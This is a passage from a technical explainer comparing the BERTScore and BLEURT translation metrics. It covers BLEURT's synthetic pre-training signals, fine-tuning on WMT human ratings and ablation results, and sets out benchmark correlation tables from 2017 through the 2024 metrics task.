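BLEURT is thus partly trained to imitate BERTScore. For each of the 6.5 million pairs, it has to predict BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 from the CLS vector. Those scores are computed with BERT-large uncased, the same model that the larger BLEURT starts from, so these targets add no outside knowledge of language. They probably help because the CLS vector contains little information about meaning before fine-tuning, and learning to predict BERTScore forces it to summarize the comparison that the token vectors already allow. The two metrics are therefore not independent, and if both rate the same system higher, this is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated metrics.

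The back-translation likelihood measures how probable it is that a round trip through another language would turn one sentence into the other. Write *z* for the reference, *z̃* for the candidate and *f* for a French sentence. Then

$$P(\tilde z \mid z) = \sum_{f} P_{\text{fr→en}}(\tilde z \mid f)\; P_{\text{en→fr}}(f \mid z)$$

Nobody can sum over all French sentences, so Sellam and colleagues keep only the likeliest French translation, *f\**, and treat its probability as 1. The signal is the logarithm of the remaining term, divided by the length of the candidate in tokens:

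$$\tau = \frac{\log P_{\text{fr→en}}(\tilde z \mid f^*)}{|\tilde z|}$$

Without the division by length, long sentences would look improbable just because they have more words. The same quantity is also computed from candidate to reference, and both calculations are repeated with German as the pivot language, which gives the four signals.

The entailment signal comes from a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Sellam and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, which has about 392,000 training pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They gave the model the reference as the premise and recorded the probability it assigned to each label. This model makes mistakes too. The larger BERT of Devlin and colleagues labelled about 87% of MNLI's test pairs correctly.

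The flag indicates whether the candidate came from back-translation or mask-filling. Since back-translation usually keeps the meaning and mask-filling often doesn't, the flag is a rough label for whether the candidate is a paraphrase, and it takes no extra work to produce.

### An illustration with a changed date

The following sentences are invented, but they show what the signals add to one another. Let the reference be *The bridge opened to traffic on 4 May 1932*. The three methods might give:

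- mask-filling: *The bridge opened to traffic on 4 June 1932*
- back-translation: *The bridge was opened to traffic on May 4, 1932*
- word dropping, applied to the back-translation: *The bridge was opened to traffic*

Random deletion would rarely remove such a tidy phrase, but removing one keeps the example readable. The counts below ignore punctuation and capitals, and the entries in words are expectations based on how each signal works.

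| Signal | Date changed | Back-translated | Words dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, *n* up to four, unsmoothed | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Single-word recall | 8/9 | 9/9 | 5/9 |
| Single-word precision | 8/9 | 9/10 | 5/6 |
| BERTScore | very high | high | high precision, lower recall |
| Back-translation likelihood | low | high | low where the model must restore the date |
| Entailment | contradiction | entailment | entailment |

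BLEU gives the false sentence more than twice the score of the faithful one, because replacing one word breaks fewer n-grams than reordering a date and adding *was*.

BERTScore also gives the false sentence a high score. Eight of its nine words are identical to words in the reference, and *June* and *May* have similar vectors. If the identical words match at 0.98 and the two months at 0.90, precision and recall are both (8 × 0.98 + 0.90) / 9 ≈ 0.97. Averaging over nine tokens reduces the effect of the one wrong token. The same happens with real examples. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing *seven* coworkers to *eight* moved BERTScore by less than 0.3%.

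An entailment model doesn't average over words. The right label here is contradiction, however many other words match, because a bridge that opened on 4 May did not open on 4 June. The back-translation likelihood should drop too, since a translation model is unlikely to translate the French or German for *May* as *June*. If it gives each expected word a probability of 0.8 and *June* a probability of 0.0001, the signal falls from −0.22 to −1.22.

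The entailment signal can miss omissions, as the shortened sentence shows. The reference entails that the bridge was opened to traffic, so the label is entailment even though the date is missing. In this case, the omission lowers the recall scores of ROUGE and BERTScore. In *MENLI*, a study that builds metrics directly from entailment models, Chen and Eger (2022) argue that a good candidate should be equivalent to the reference, which means that each must entail the other. BLEURT's entailment signal covers only the direction from reference to candidate.

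The pair with the changed date therefore has a high BERTScore and a high probability of contradiction. The model has to predict both numbers from one CLS vector, so that vector must encode that the sentences are nearly identical and that they contradict each other. Fine-tuning on human ratings can then adjust how much each affects the score.

How much of the entailment signal survives in the finished metric is less clear. Chen and Eger tested metrics on pairs in which one candidate was a faithful paraphrase and the other a near copy of the reference with a planted error. Entailment models chose correctly more than 90% of the time for wrong names, numbers and negations, although the number test left out dates. Averaging such a model into BLEURT's score, with a weight of 0.2, made BLEURT roughly 10% to 20% better at these choices. If BLEURT had absorbed everything an entailment model can detect,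 the addition should have changed little. (The entailment models in that study were newer and stronger than the one that labelled BLEURT's training pairs, which may explain part of the gain.)

### Combining the signals

Each signal gets its own linear layer on the CLS vector. For numerical signals, the loss is the squared error divided by the number of values, so ROUGE with its three values doesn't count three times as much as BLEU with one. The entailment probabilities and the flag use cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the model reproduces the given probabilities. Sellam and colleagues also normalize the numerical signals before training. Without this step, BERTScore would have little influence because its raw values fall in a narrow range.

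The total loss over *M* synthetic pairs and *K* signals is a weighted sum:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\gamma_1 L_{1m} + \gamma_2 L_{2m} + \dots + \gamma_K L_{Km}\right)$$

Here *L<sub>km</sub>* is the loss for signal *k* on pair *m*, and *γ<sub>k</sub>* is the signal's weight. The loss grows as BLEURT's prediction moves away from the signal's value.

Sellam and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, which means trying combinations from a fixed list and keeping the best. To keep the list short, they used only three weights: one for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, one for the four likelihoods, and one for entailment and the flag. They judged each combination by how well BLEURT did on the WMT 2017 validation data, which was 10% of the 5,360 ratings, or about 540. So a few human ratings do influence synthetic pre-training. Because of the grouping, the search could not lower BLEU's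 weight without also lowering BERTScore's.

Training ran for 800,000 steps with 32 pairs per step. That makes 25.6 million pairs, or about four passes over the synthetic data.

### Fine-tuning on human ratings

For each WMT test year, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on the ratings from all earlier years, using only translations into English. This gave 5,360 training records for the 2017 test, 9,492 for 2018 and 147,691 for 2019. The 2019 set is much larger because the 2018 round added about 138,000 records. Those records are less reliable because too few raters judged each translation that year.

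Fine-tuning took 40,000 steps, again with 32 pairs each, or 1.28 million pairs in total. With the smallest set, the model goes through about 4,800 translations roughly 265 times, more than enough to memorize them. To guard against this, Sellam and colleagues held back 10% of the records (5% for 2019) and tested the model on them every 1,500 steps. They kept the version with the highest Kendall's tau, and made sure that no source sentence appeared in both the training and held-out records.

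Training on more ratings does not always produce a better metric. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RoBLEURT Submission for the WMT2021 Metrics Task*, trained a close relative of BLEURT on 247,000 WMT records, of which 237,000 came from the noisy rounds of 2018 and 2019. Removing the noisy records left about 10,000 careful ratings and raised the average DARR over five language pairs in the 2020 data from 0.191 to 0.224. Keeping the noisy records but replacing their scores with those of existing metrics gave 0.235. The model had already learned from pairs labelled by a strong metric, so it needed fewer ratings than a model starting from plain BERT would.

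What BLEURT measures also depends on the ratings. WMT's raters rated how far they agreed that a translation adequately expressed the meaning of the reference, so in principle BLEURT measures adequacy. But Google Research notes that these ratings correlate closely with fluency, and that the synthetic noise further blurs the distinction. A low score can therefore reflect either an inaccurate meaning or clumsy wording. Anyone with ratings for another task can fine-tune BLEURT further on them.

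### Which parts of the synthetic stage help

Sellam and colleagues trained each version of BLEURT with and without synthetic pre-training. The figures are Kendall's tau for single sentences, averaged over seven language pairs.

| Test year | Ratings | BERT-base, without → with | BERT-large, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 0.568 → 0.610 | 0.598 → 0.625 |
| 2018 | 9,492 | 0.336 → 0.349 | 0.345 → 0.356 |
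| 2019 | 147,691 | 0.323 → 0.336 | 0.332 → 0.338 |

Synthetic pre-training helps in every comparison, and it helps the smaller model more. In all three years, BERT-base with synthetic pre-training beats BERT-large without it, so a team with limited hardware gains more from the synthetic data than from a model three times the size. Sellam and colleagues attribute the larger gains of 2017 to the smaller training set, which is probably only part of the explanation. The 2018 set was not much bigger, but the gain for BERT-base fell from 0.042 to 0.013 and stayed there in 2019, when there were 15 times as many ratings. The test ratings for 2018 and 2019 were also noisier, which lowers every correlation and shrinks the differences between models. Synthetic pre-training matters more when the rated translations BLEURT is trained on are much worse than the ones it has to judge, which is the situation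 Sellam and colleagues designed it for.

Two sets of ablations on the 2017 data, whose ratings are the most reliable, tested which signals were responsible. One set pre-trained BLEURT on a single signal and compared it with BLEURT without synthetic pre-training. The other used all the signals except one. Both sets showed that BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods improve BLEURT, while BLEU and ROUGE make it worse. The bridge example suggests that this is because a model that learns to predict BLEU learns to prefer the wrong date to the paraphrase, and fine-tuning then has to undo this with a few thousand ratings.

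Sellam and colleagues still kept BLEU and ROUGE. In a footnote, they acknowledge that dropping the two might slightly improve the 2017 results, but they worry that this could hurt on future tasks where BLEU or ROUGE does agree with human judges, and they leave the question open. The worry is reasonable for a metric meant for all kinds of generated text, since word overlap matters more in some tasks than in translation. But they had evidence that keeping the two hurt on one task, and only a conjecture that it would help on others. Giving BLEU and ROUGE a small weight of their own would have been a safer hedge.

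In tests of different lengths for the synthetic-data stage, most of the gain came in the first 400,000 of the 800,000 steps, or about two passes over the data. Anyone repeating the procedure could therefore halve the computation for this stage and lose little of the gain.

Sellam, Pu and colleagues tested the whole stage again in *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020). They retrained the English BLEURT for that year's WMT contest and compared it with a plain BERT-large trained directly on the ratings. On the 2019 data, BLEURT had the higher DARR in all seven language pairs, averaging 0.339 against 0.326. For whole systems the advantage disappeared. BLEURT's average correlation was 0.966, against 0.958 for BERT-large and 0.974 for BERT-base. Without Gujarati to English, which accounted for nearly all of the spread, all three are at about 0.98.

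When Sellam, Pu and colleagues extended BLEURT to other languages, they dropped the synthetic stage because early experiments with it were inconclusive, and instead pooled the ratings from all languages. On translations into English, their best multilingual model reached an average DARR of 0.335, almost as high as the English BLEURT. A large pool of ratings and a bigger pretraining corpus can apparently provide much of the benefit of the synthetic stage.

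### Later versions of the recipe

Wan and colleagues kept the idea of a synthetic stage, but suspected that Wikipedia text, which doesn't come from translation, and labels from unreliable metrics such as BLEU might harm the model. They instead ran real translation systems on WMT's parallel texts, dropped words from 30% of the outputs, and labelled about two million examples per language pair with COMET, a metric that others had fine-tuned on human ratings. Adding this stage raised average DARR on five language pairs from 0.186 to 0.235. The gain is much larger than BLEURT's gains for 2018 and 2019, but Wan and colleagues compared their synthetic data with no synthetic data, not with BLEURT's synthetic data. COMET's labels also pass on what it learned from human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from more realistic sentences and how much from better labels.

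Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) reused mask-filling, back-translation and word dropping in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, the paper behind BLEURT-20, to make 80 million sentence pairs in 13 languages. This time they used the pairs to train small copies of a large, finished metric on that metric's scores.

Google's later MetricX metrics have no separate synthetic stage. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) mix synthetic examples into the fine-tuning itself. For each type of error, they add one synthetic example per 100 human-rated ones in the first round and one per 5,000 in the second. They also replace the signals with fixed scores on the MQM scale, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst. An empty translation or a fluent sentence unrelated to the source gets 25, and a missing full stop gets 1. Each example targets a failure they had observed. Adding synthetic data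 raised how often their model ranked an empty translation below the original from 51% to 94%. For translations with part of the text cut off, the increase was from 69% to 96%. The model hardly improved on missing punctuation. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) continues the approach, again with a small share of synthetic examples.

Fixed scores work for gross errors, but they would fail on the bridge sentence. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, a speech translation metric that needs no reference, point out that changing one or two words may ruin the meaning or barely affect it, so no simple rule can assign the right score. For subtler differences, they label real machine translations with two existing metrics, one of which is MetricX-24. Their training resembles BLEURT's, but the stages overlap. It starts on synthetic and machine-labelled data alone, and human ratings enter after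 10,000 steps and grow to 9% of the examples. They also keep a separate output layer for each source of labels, as BLEURT does during synthetic pre-training. When they sent the synthetic examples to the layer that predicts human ratings, it agreed slightly less with people. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on translation for 1,600 languages, uses a similar design, with one output layer for each of six kinds of human rating and a seventh for synthetic data.

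## How does soft matching differ from fine-tuning on human ratings?

BERTScore and BLEURT can both start from the same BERT-large parameters. When they do, any difference between their scores comes from how each metric uses the model.

| | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the encoder | each text alone | both texts in one sequence |
| From vectors to a score | fixed rule, the average of the best matches | learned weights on the CLS vector |
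| What a user can inspect | the similarity of every pair of tokens | one number |
| Use of human ratings | choosing a layer | training every parameter on thousands of ratings |
| Swapping the two texts | same F1, unless idf weighting is on | the score may change |
| Vectors of the reference | reusable for every candidate | computed again for every candidate |

### Encoding the texts apart or together

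BERTScore encodes each text separately, so it takes less computation than BLEURT when many candidates share a reference. To score 100 versions of a translation system on 2,000 sentences, BERTScore needs 2,000 encodings for the references and 200,000 for the candidates, and the rest is vector multiplication. BLEURT also needs 200,000 passes through the model, but each input is about twice as long because it contains both texts. Self-attention relates every token to every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of token pairs in each layer. The gap widens when 100 candidates are compared with one another. BERTScore needs 100 encodings for that, while BLEURT needs 9,900 passes, one for each ordered pair. BLEURT also has to fit both texts within BERT's limit of 512 tokens.

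Without idf weighting, swapping the candidate and reference doesn't change BERTScore's F1. The rows of the similarity table become columns, so precision and recall swap values and their harmonic mean stays the same. In the cat example, recall would become 0.875 and precision 0.75, and F1 would still be 0.81. With idf weighting, F1 can change, because BERTScore computes the weights from whichever texts the user enters as references.

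BLEURT's formula has no such symmetry. The reference always comes first, and during synthetic pre-training the first text was always the intact Wikipedia sentence. This is a drawback in a general measure of similarity. To measure how similar two candidate translations were, Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, could use BERTScore unchanged but used a symmetric variant of BLEURT. Some asymmetry is reasonable for judging translations, though, since the reference is supposed to be right and the candidate may not be.

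### A fixed rule or learned weights

BERTScore always gives an exact copy of the reference the maximum score of 1, but BLEURT's formula doesn't guarantee that a copy scores highest. BLEURT can, however, learn how much each kind of error bothers people. Without idf weighting, BERTScore's greedy matching counts the wrong month in the bridge example as one token of nine, however serious raters consider the error. Sellam and colleagues say that developers can also tune a trained metric to one property, such as grammar or faithfulness. BERTScore measures resemblance to the reference, whichever property its user cares about.

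A metric can learn its weights from human ratings only if someone has collected those ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with RUSE, an earlier metric that trains a small network on sentence vectors to predict ratings, but only for translations into English. No trained RUSE models were available for translations out of English, so they report no RUSE results there, whereas BERTScore needed only a multilingual or Chinese encoder.

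The fixed rule also makes errors easier to trace. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022), a study of social bias in metrics, used the reference *The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help*. Its two candidates replaced the second *the nurse* with *she* and with *he*. Nothing in the sentence reveals the nurse's gender, so the candidates deserve equal scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, BERTScore gave them 73 and 53, and BLEURT gave them 97 and 88. For matching metrics a user can look for the cause. In a map of MoverScore's matches, *she* was paired with *nurse* but *he* with *the*, which points to an association in BERT's vectors. For BLEURT, the user has two numbers and no map. (The map is only a partial explanation, because each vector also contains information about the rest of its sentence.)

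Of the five metrics in that study that use a pretrained language model, BLEURT was the most biased across six kinds of bias. The type of metric affected bias more than the size of the encoder did. The study conjectures that training on human ratings adds further bias.

### Three scores from one encoder

Sellam and colleagues ran a nearly controlled comparison on the WMT 2017 translations into English. They trained BLEURT with and without the synthetic stage and ran BERTScore on the same uncased BERT-large model. The figures are Kendall's tau for single sentences, averaged over seven language pairs.

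| Metric, all on BERT-large | Tau | Pairs ordered as the raters order them |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.533 | 77 of 100 |
| Direct fine-tuning on ratings | 0.598 | 80 of 100 |
| Synthetic pre-training, then fine-tuning (BLEURT) | 0.625 | 81 of 100 |

(The last column is (1 + tau)/2 and ignores ties.)

Direct fine-tuning brings 0.065 of the total gain of 0.092, and synthetic pre-training brings the other 0.027. Fine-tuning beats BERTScore on all seven language pairs, with margins from 0.037 for Chinese to 0.107 for Latvian. The training ratings contain no translations from either language, so the model must have learned something more general than the typical mistakes of a few source languages.

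The comparison uses BERT-large for both methods, but Zhang and colleagues recommend RoBERTa-large for BERTScore. With RoBERTa-large, BERTScore reached 0.580, which closes nearly three quarters of the gap to direct fine-tuning. On Chinese to English it scored higher than direct fine-tuning, at 0.588 against 0.559. Sellam and colleagues did not fine-tune RoBERTa, so there is no comparison of the two methods on the better encoder.

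The test also favours a trained metric, because the training ratings come from the 2015 and 2016 rounds of the same contest. BERTScore's developers also used some of these ratings to choose its layers, but BERTScore benefited much less from them.

Finally, the last row doesn't represent fine-tuning alone, because BERTScore is itself one of the signals in the synthetic stage.

### Which part of fine-tuning does the work?

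Direct fine-tuning differs from BERTScore in three ways: the model encodes the texts together, a learned layer replaces the fixed rule, and training adjusts the encoder. In *Machine Translation Evaluation with BERT Regressor*, Shimanaka, Kajiwara and Komachi (2019) separated some of these changes on the same WMT 2017 test, using the smaller BERT and the same 5,360 training ratings. Their figures are Pearson correlations, so they can't be compared with the taus above. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of BERTScore on the same data.

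| Metric, all on BERT-base | Pearson's *r*, average |
|---|---|
| BERTScore, no idf | 0.717 |
| Texts encoded apart, encoder frozen, learned readout | 0.669 |
| Texts encoded together, encoder frozen, learned readout | 0.687 |
| Texts encoded together, encoder fine-tuned | 0.788 |

Joint encoding alone raises the correlation by only 0.018, and slightly lowers it on German and Turkish. Fine-tuning the encoder adds 0.101. A learned readout on a frozen encoder does worse than BERTScore's untrained rule, even though Shimanaka and colleagues allowed it up to three hidden layers and fed it CLS vectors from BERT's last four layers. This fits Devlin and colleagues' warning that the CLS vector means little before fine-tuning. BERTScore's greedy matching instead uses the token vectors, which are useful without further training.

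The experiment did not test an encoder that is fine-tuned but processes the texts separately, so joint encoding may help more once the encoder can adapt to it. COMET uses the untested design. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes how COMET turns the source text, the candidate and the reference into three separate vectors and passes them to a small network, with training on human ratings. A fine-tuned metric can therefore have reusable reference vectors, but it still lacks the table of token matches.

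The results of Shimanaka and colleagues also cast some doubt on the size of the gain from synthetic pre-training. They fine-tuned BERT-base directly on human ratings and got an average Pearson correlation of 0.788. Sellam and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on the same ratings and got 0.758, with lower correlations on all seven language pairs. With synthetic pre-training, their BERT-base version reached 0.802, a gain of 0.044 over their own baseline but only 0.014 over that of Shimanaka and colleagues.

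Shimanaka and colleagues made three or four passes over the ratings and searched for a good learning rate, while Sellam and colleagues used a single lower rate and trained for far longer. Better training settings would probably have strengthened the baseline without synthetic data. Whether the same holds for BERT-large is unknown, since Shimanaka and colleagues tested only the smaller model.

### A trained encoder with the matching rule unchanged

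It is also possible to train the encoder and keep BERTScore's rule. Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT for MoverScore on two entailment datasets and on a set of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, reasoning that such tasks require a good grasp of sentence meaning. Zhang and colleagues took the encoder trained on MNLI, the larger entailment dataset, and used it in BERTScore. Everything else stayed the same, including idf weighting. These are the Pearson correlations on WMT 2017:

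| Translations from | Plain BERT | Entailment-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| German | 0.681 | 0.701 |
| Finnish | 0.818 | 0.825 |
| Latvian | 0.709 | 0.737 |
| Russian | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| Turkish | 0.716 | 0.744 |
| Chinese | 0.710 | 0.725 |

The correlation rises for all seven languages, by 0.015 on average. This BERTScore is still a matching metric, because its encoder was not trained on ratings of translations. Shimanaka and colleagues gained about five times as much over BERTScore by fine-tuning on ratings.

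The benefit shrinks with a stronger encoder. When Zhang and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with a version trained on MNLI, the correlation rose for five of the seven languages and fell for Finnish and Chinese, and the average went from 0.759 to 0.764. The choice of task matters as well. A BERT trained to recognise paraphrases did worse than plain BERT on all seven. (That encoder distinguishes capital letters and the plain one doesn't, so the training may not be the only cause.)

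The entailment task probably helps because it forces the encoder to separate sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Results on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs made by scrambling words, support this. For example, *Flights from New York to Florida* may become *Flights from Florida to New York*. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a metric gives a true paraphrase a higher score than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore with RoBERTa-large got 0.685, and the entailment-trained version got 0.770. Their appendix recommends the entailment-trained RoBERTa for English, although their main text recommends the plain one.

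### Fit against robustness

Both teams argued about the merits of training before anyone had thoroughly compared the two metrics. Zhang and colleagues objected that trained metrics need costly human judgements for each dataset and may generalise poorly to new subject areas, even in a language and task they were trained on. They pointed out that the model underneath BERTScore is not optimised for any particular evaluation task.

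The BERTScore paper cites a BERT classifier trained to recognise duplicate questions on Quora. It scored 0.963 on other Quora questions but 0.351 on PAWS, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of duplication. BERTScore fell only from 0.761 to 0.685. When the classifier's developers added scrambled pairs to its training data, however, its score on PAWS rose to 0.831, well above BERTScore's.

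Zhang and colleagues were worried about older trained translation metrics such as RUSE, whose sentence vectors stay fixed during training. BLEURT adjusts every parameter of BERT, so it can fit the peculiarities of its training data much more closely. If their worry was justified for RUSE, it should apply even more to BLEURT.

Sellam and colleagues largely accepted the premise. They described a trade-off between "expressivity", a trained metric's ability to fit human ratings closely, and "robustness", which they credited to metrics with hand-written rules, including BERTScore. A matching metric doesn't assume that the texts it scores resemble any set of rated texts, and it may do better where ratings are scarce. They also described quality drift, a problem that Zhang and colleagues had not discussed. Generation systems improve, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell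 the best systems of 2019 apart.

"BLEURT: Learning Robust Metrics for Text Generation" claims that synthetic pre-training removes the need to choose between fitting human ratings closely and handling unfamiliar text. A metric can't be trained on the output of systems that don't exist yet, so the paper aims for variety in the altered sentences instead. Fine-tuning would then only have to fit the ratings, because the model would already have learned from a wider range of possible errors.

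The WMT 2017 figures support the claim about fit, but they can't settle the one about robustness, because the training and test ratings are so alike. Sellam and colleagues therefore also trained on bad translations and tested on good ones, and pre-training helped a great deal there. In later tests on biomedical text, Zouhar and colleagues found that fine-tuned metrics lost much of their advantage over word-counting metrics, though COMET still agreed best with the annotators. They also found that BERTScore improved when its encoder was given more training on biomedical text, so the robustness of matching is limited by what the encoder has been trained on.

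## How closely do the two metrics agree with human judges?

In the papers that introduced them, BERTScore and BLEURT both agreed with human raters much better than BLEU did. BLEURT did better than BERTScore on average, but its lead narrowed from one test year to the next. By 2024, metrics built on much larger models had overtaken both. The 2025 round of tests produced a ranking that its organisers could not fully explain.

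### BERTScore on the 2018 translations

Zhang and colleagues based their main claims on WMT 2018, which had 149 translation systems in 14 language pairs. These are their results for translations into English, using BERTScore's F1 with RoBERTa-large:

| Translations from | Systems | Single sentences: BLEU | BERTScore | Whole systems: BLEU | BERTScore | Best system found: BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
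| Czech | 5 | 0.233 | 0.404 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 13% | 18% |
| German | 16 | 0.415 | 0.550 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 80% | 82% |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.285 | 0.397 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 76% | 77% |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.154 | 0.296 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 46% | 50% |
| Russian | 8 | 0.228 | 0.353 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 23% | 26% |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.145 | 0.292 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 10% | 14% |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.178 | 0.264 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 66% | 67% |

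The figures for single sentences are DARR, a form of Kendall's tau that keeps only pairs of translations with clearly different ratings. For German, BERTScore's 0.550 means that it ordered about 78 of every 100 such pairs as the raters did, compared with 71 for BLEU. Over the seven languages, BERTScore averaged 0.365, compared with 0.325 for RUSE, an older metric trained on human ratings, and 0.234 for BLEU.

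For whole systems, BLEU's Pearson correlation with human judgments was already 0.97 or above for every language except Turkish, so BERTScore had little room to improve on it. Averaging over thousands of sentences cancels many of the mistakes BLEU makes on single ones.

The last two columns come from a model selection test, which is closer to how developers use metrics. Because five or sixteen systems are too few for such a test, Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial "hybrid" systems per language pair by mixing sentences from the real systems' outputs. They drew 100 hybrids at random, checked whether the hybrid with the highest metric score also had the highest human score, and repeated this 100,000 times. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The two matched in 45% of draws on average for BLEU and 48% for BERTScore, a small gain compared with BERTScore's large one on single sentences.

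The results for translations out of English were more mixed. With multilingual BERT, BERTScore averaged 0.515 on single sentences, against 0.383 for BLEU. But it found the best hybrid in only 3% of the draws for Turkish and 8% for Finnish. YiSi-1, a matching metric that at the time used fixed word vectors, did so in 40% and 23%.

### Five Turkish systems

Turkish to English is the only row in which BERTScore agrees with the raters less well than BLEU on whole systems. Its other variants on the same translations give a stranger picture:

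| Turkish to English | Single sentences | Five real systems | 10,000 hybrids | Best hybrid found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.145 | 0.657 | 0.586 | 9.5% |
| BERTScore precision | 0.280 | 0.791 | 0.846 | 14.0% |
| BERTScore recall | 0.290 | 0.054 | 0.540 | 0.5% |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.292 | 0.499 | 0.760 | 14.2% |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.296 | 0.826 | 0.453 | 0.4% |

On single sentences, the four BERTScore variants' correlations with human judgments are within 0.016 of one another and about twice BLEU's. On the five real systems, the correlations range from 0.054 for recall to 0.826 for F1 with idf weighting. But on the hybrid systems, plain F1 is far ahead of F1 with idf weighting, and in the model selection test, both recall and F1 with idf weighting do worse than guessing.

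The most likely cause is the small number of systems. A correlation over five points can change greatly if two systems with nearly equal scores swap places. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.499 over five points runs from about −0.7 to 0.96. The interval for BLEU's 0.657 is almost as wide, so the two results don't show that BLEU was better. With 14 systems, as for Chinese, the interval for BERTScore's 0.988 is roughly 0.96 to 1.00.

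A small number of systems does not always make the correlation erratic. Czech also had five, and every BERTScore variant reached at least 0.98 there. The correlation is stable when the systems differ a lot in quality but unstable when they are close together, which is also when a developer most needs a metric. The hybrids add data points but are only a partial remedy, because they recombine sentences from the same five Turkish systems.

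### BLEURT's shrinking lead

Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on three years of WMT data, again for translations into English. These are the averages over seven language pairs in each year, with BERTScore on RoBERTa-large, where BLEURT's lead is smaller than on a shared encoder:

| Test year | Tau: BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | BLEURT's lead over BERTScore | Official measure: BERTScore | BLEURT |
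|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.324 | 0.580 | 0.625 | 0.045 | 0.768 (Pearson) | 0.818 (Pearson) |
| 2018 | 0.228 | 0.329 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.371 (DARR) | 0.381 (DARR) |
| 2019 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.338 | 0.018 | 0.336 (DARR) | 0.336 (DARR) |

BLEURT's lead over BERTScore in tau shrank from 0.045 to 0.018 over the three years, and the two metrics tied in DARR in 2019. That year, BLEURT was still ahead in tau on all seven language pairs, but BERTScore was ahead in DARR on four of them.

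Sellam and colleagues point out that the ratings for 2018 and 2019 are noisier, which narrows the gap between good and bad metrics. This could account for the whole change in BLEURT's lead from 2017 to 2018, since the lead was a similar percentage of BERTScore's tau in both years (7.8% in 2017 and 8.2% in 2018). In 2019 it fell to 5.6%.

Noise is a weaker explanation for the 2019 tie. DARR drops the pairs on which the raters were nearly undecided, so it should show a real lead more clearly than tau does. But BLEURT's lead disappeared, even though it had far more training ratings, many of them noisy, than for the previous year's test.

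A more important difference may be that plain tau also compares translations of different source sentences, whereas DARR compares only translations of the same source. A model trained on ratings can learn to give lower scores to translations of hard sentences. This would raise its tau without helping anyone decide which system translates better. The 2019 results fit this explanation, but Sellam and colleagues did not test it.

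They also mention that good systems are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones. The German-to-English results are consistent with this. In 2018, DARR was 0.415 for BLEU, 0.555 for BERTScore and 0.567 for BLEURT. In 2019, it was 0.054 for BLEU, 0.193 for BERTScore and 0.169 for BLEURT. In 2019 BLEU ordered 53 of every 100 pairs correctly, barely better than chance, while BERTScore ordered about 60 and BLEURT about 58.

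### The standing in 2024

In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) tested 26 metrics on paragraphs translated from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. Many of the translations came from large language models, and professional translators or trained raters marked the errors using the MQM method. The study used BERTScore's F1 score without idf weighting and BLEURT-20, a version of BLEURT trained on human ratings up to 2019.

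The overall result is the average of six accuracies, one for whole systems and one for single segments in each language pair, though it is often called a correlation, even in the official table.

For whole systems, the organisers use *soft pairwise accuracy*. For a pair of systems, they compute a p-value from the human scores, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse and about 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. They compute a second p-value from the metric's scores. The metric's accuracy on the pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.10, the accuracy is 0.92. If the metric's is 0.97, which strongly favours the wrong system, the accuracy is 0.05. If the human p-value is 0.5, the accuracy is about 0.5 when the metric's p-value is near 0 or 1, and 1 when it is also 0.5.

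For segments, the organisers compare two translations of the same source and count how often the metric and humans agree on which is better, or that the two are tied. Metrics rarely produce exact ties, so the organisers choose a threshold for each metric and treat smaller score differences as ties.

| Metric | Whole systems | Segments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.853 | 0.596 | 0.725 |
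| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 0.857 | 0.585 | 0.721 |
| XCOMET | 0.862 | 0.576 | 0.719 |
| GEMBA-ESA (no reference) | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.711 |
| COMET-22 | 0.823 | 0.554 | 0.688 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.821 | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Candidate-only control (sentinel-cand-mqm) | 0.739 | 0.560 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore | 0.712 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| BLEU | 0.663 | 0.515 | 0.589 |
| Source-only control (sentinel-src-mqm) | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.513 |

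(A second paper prints lower values. In Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues (2024), in *METAMETRICS-MT*, two breakdown tables give BERTScore about 0.61 and the candidate-only control 0.630, but the paper's main table has 0.617 and 0.650, like the official report.)

BLEURT-20 did well for an older metric. The organisers' significance test found no significant difference between it and COMET-22. For Japanese-to-Chinese systems, BLEURT-20 was in the top group with 0.887, four groups above BERTScore.

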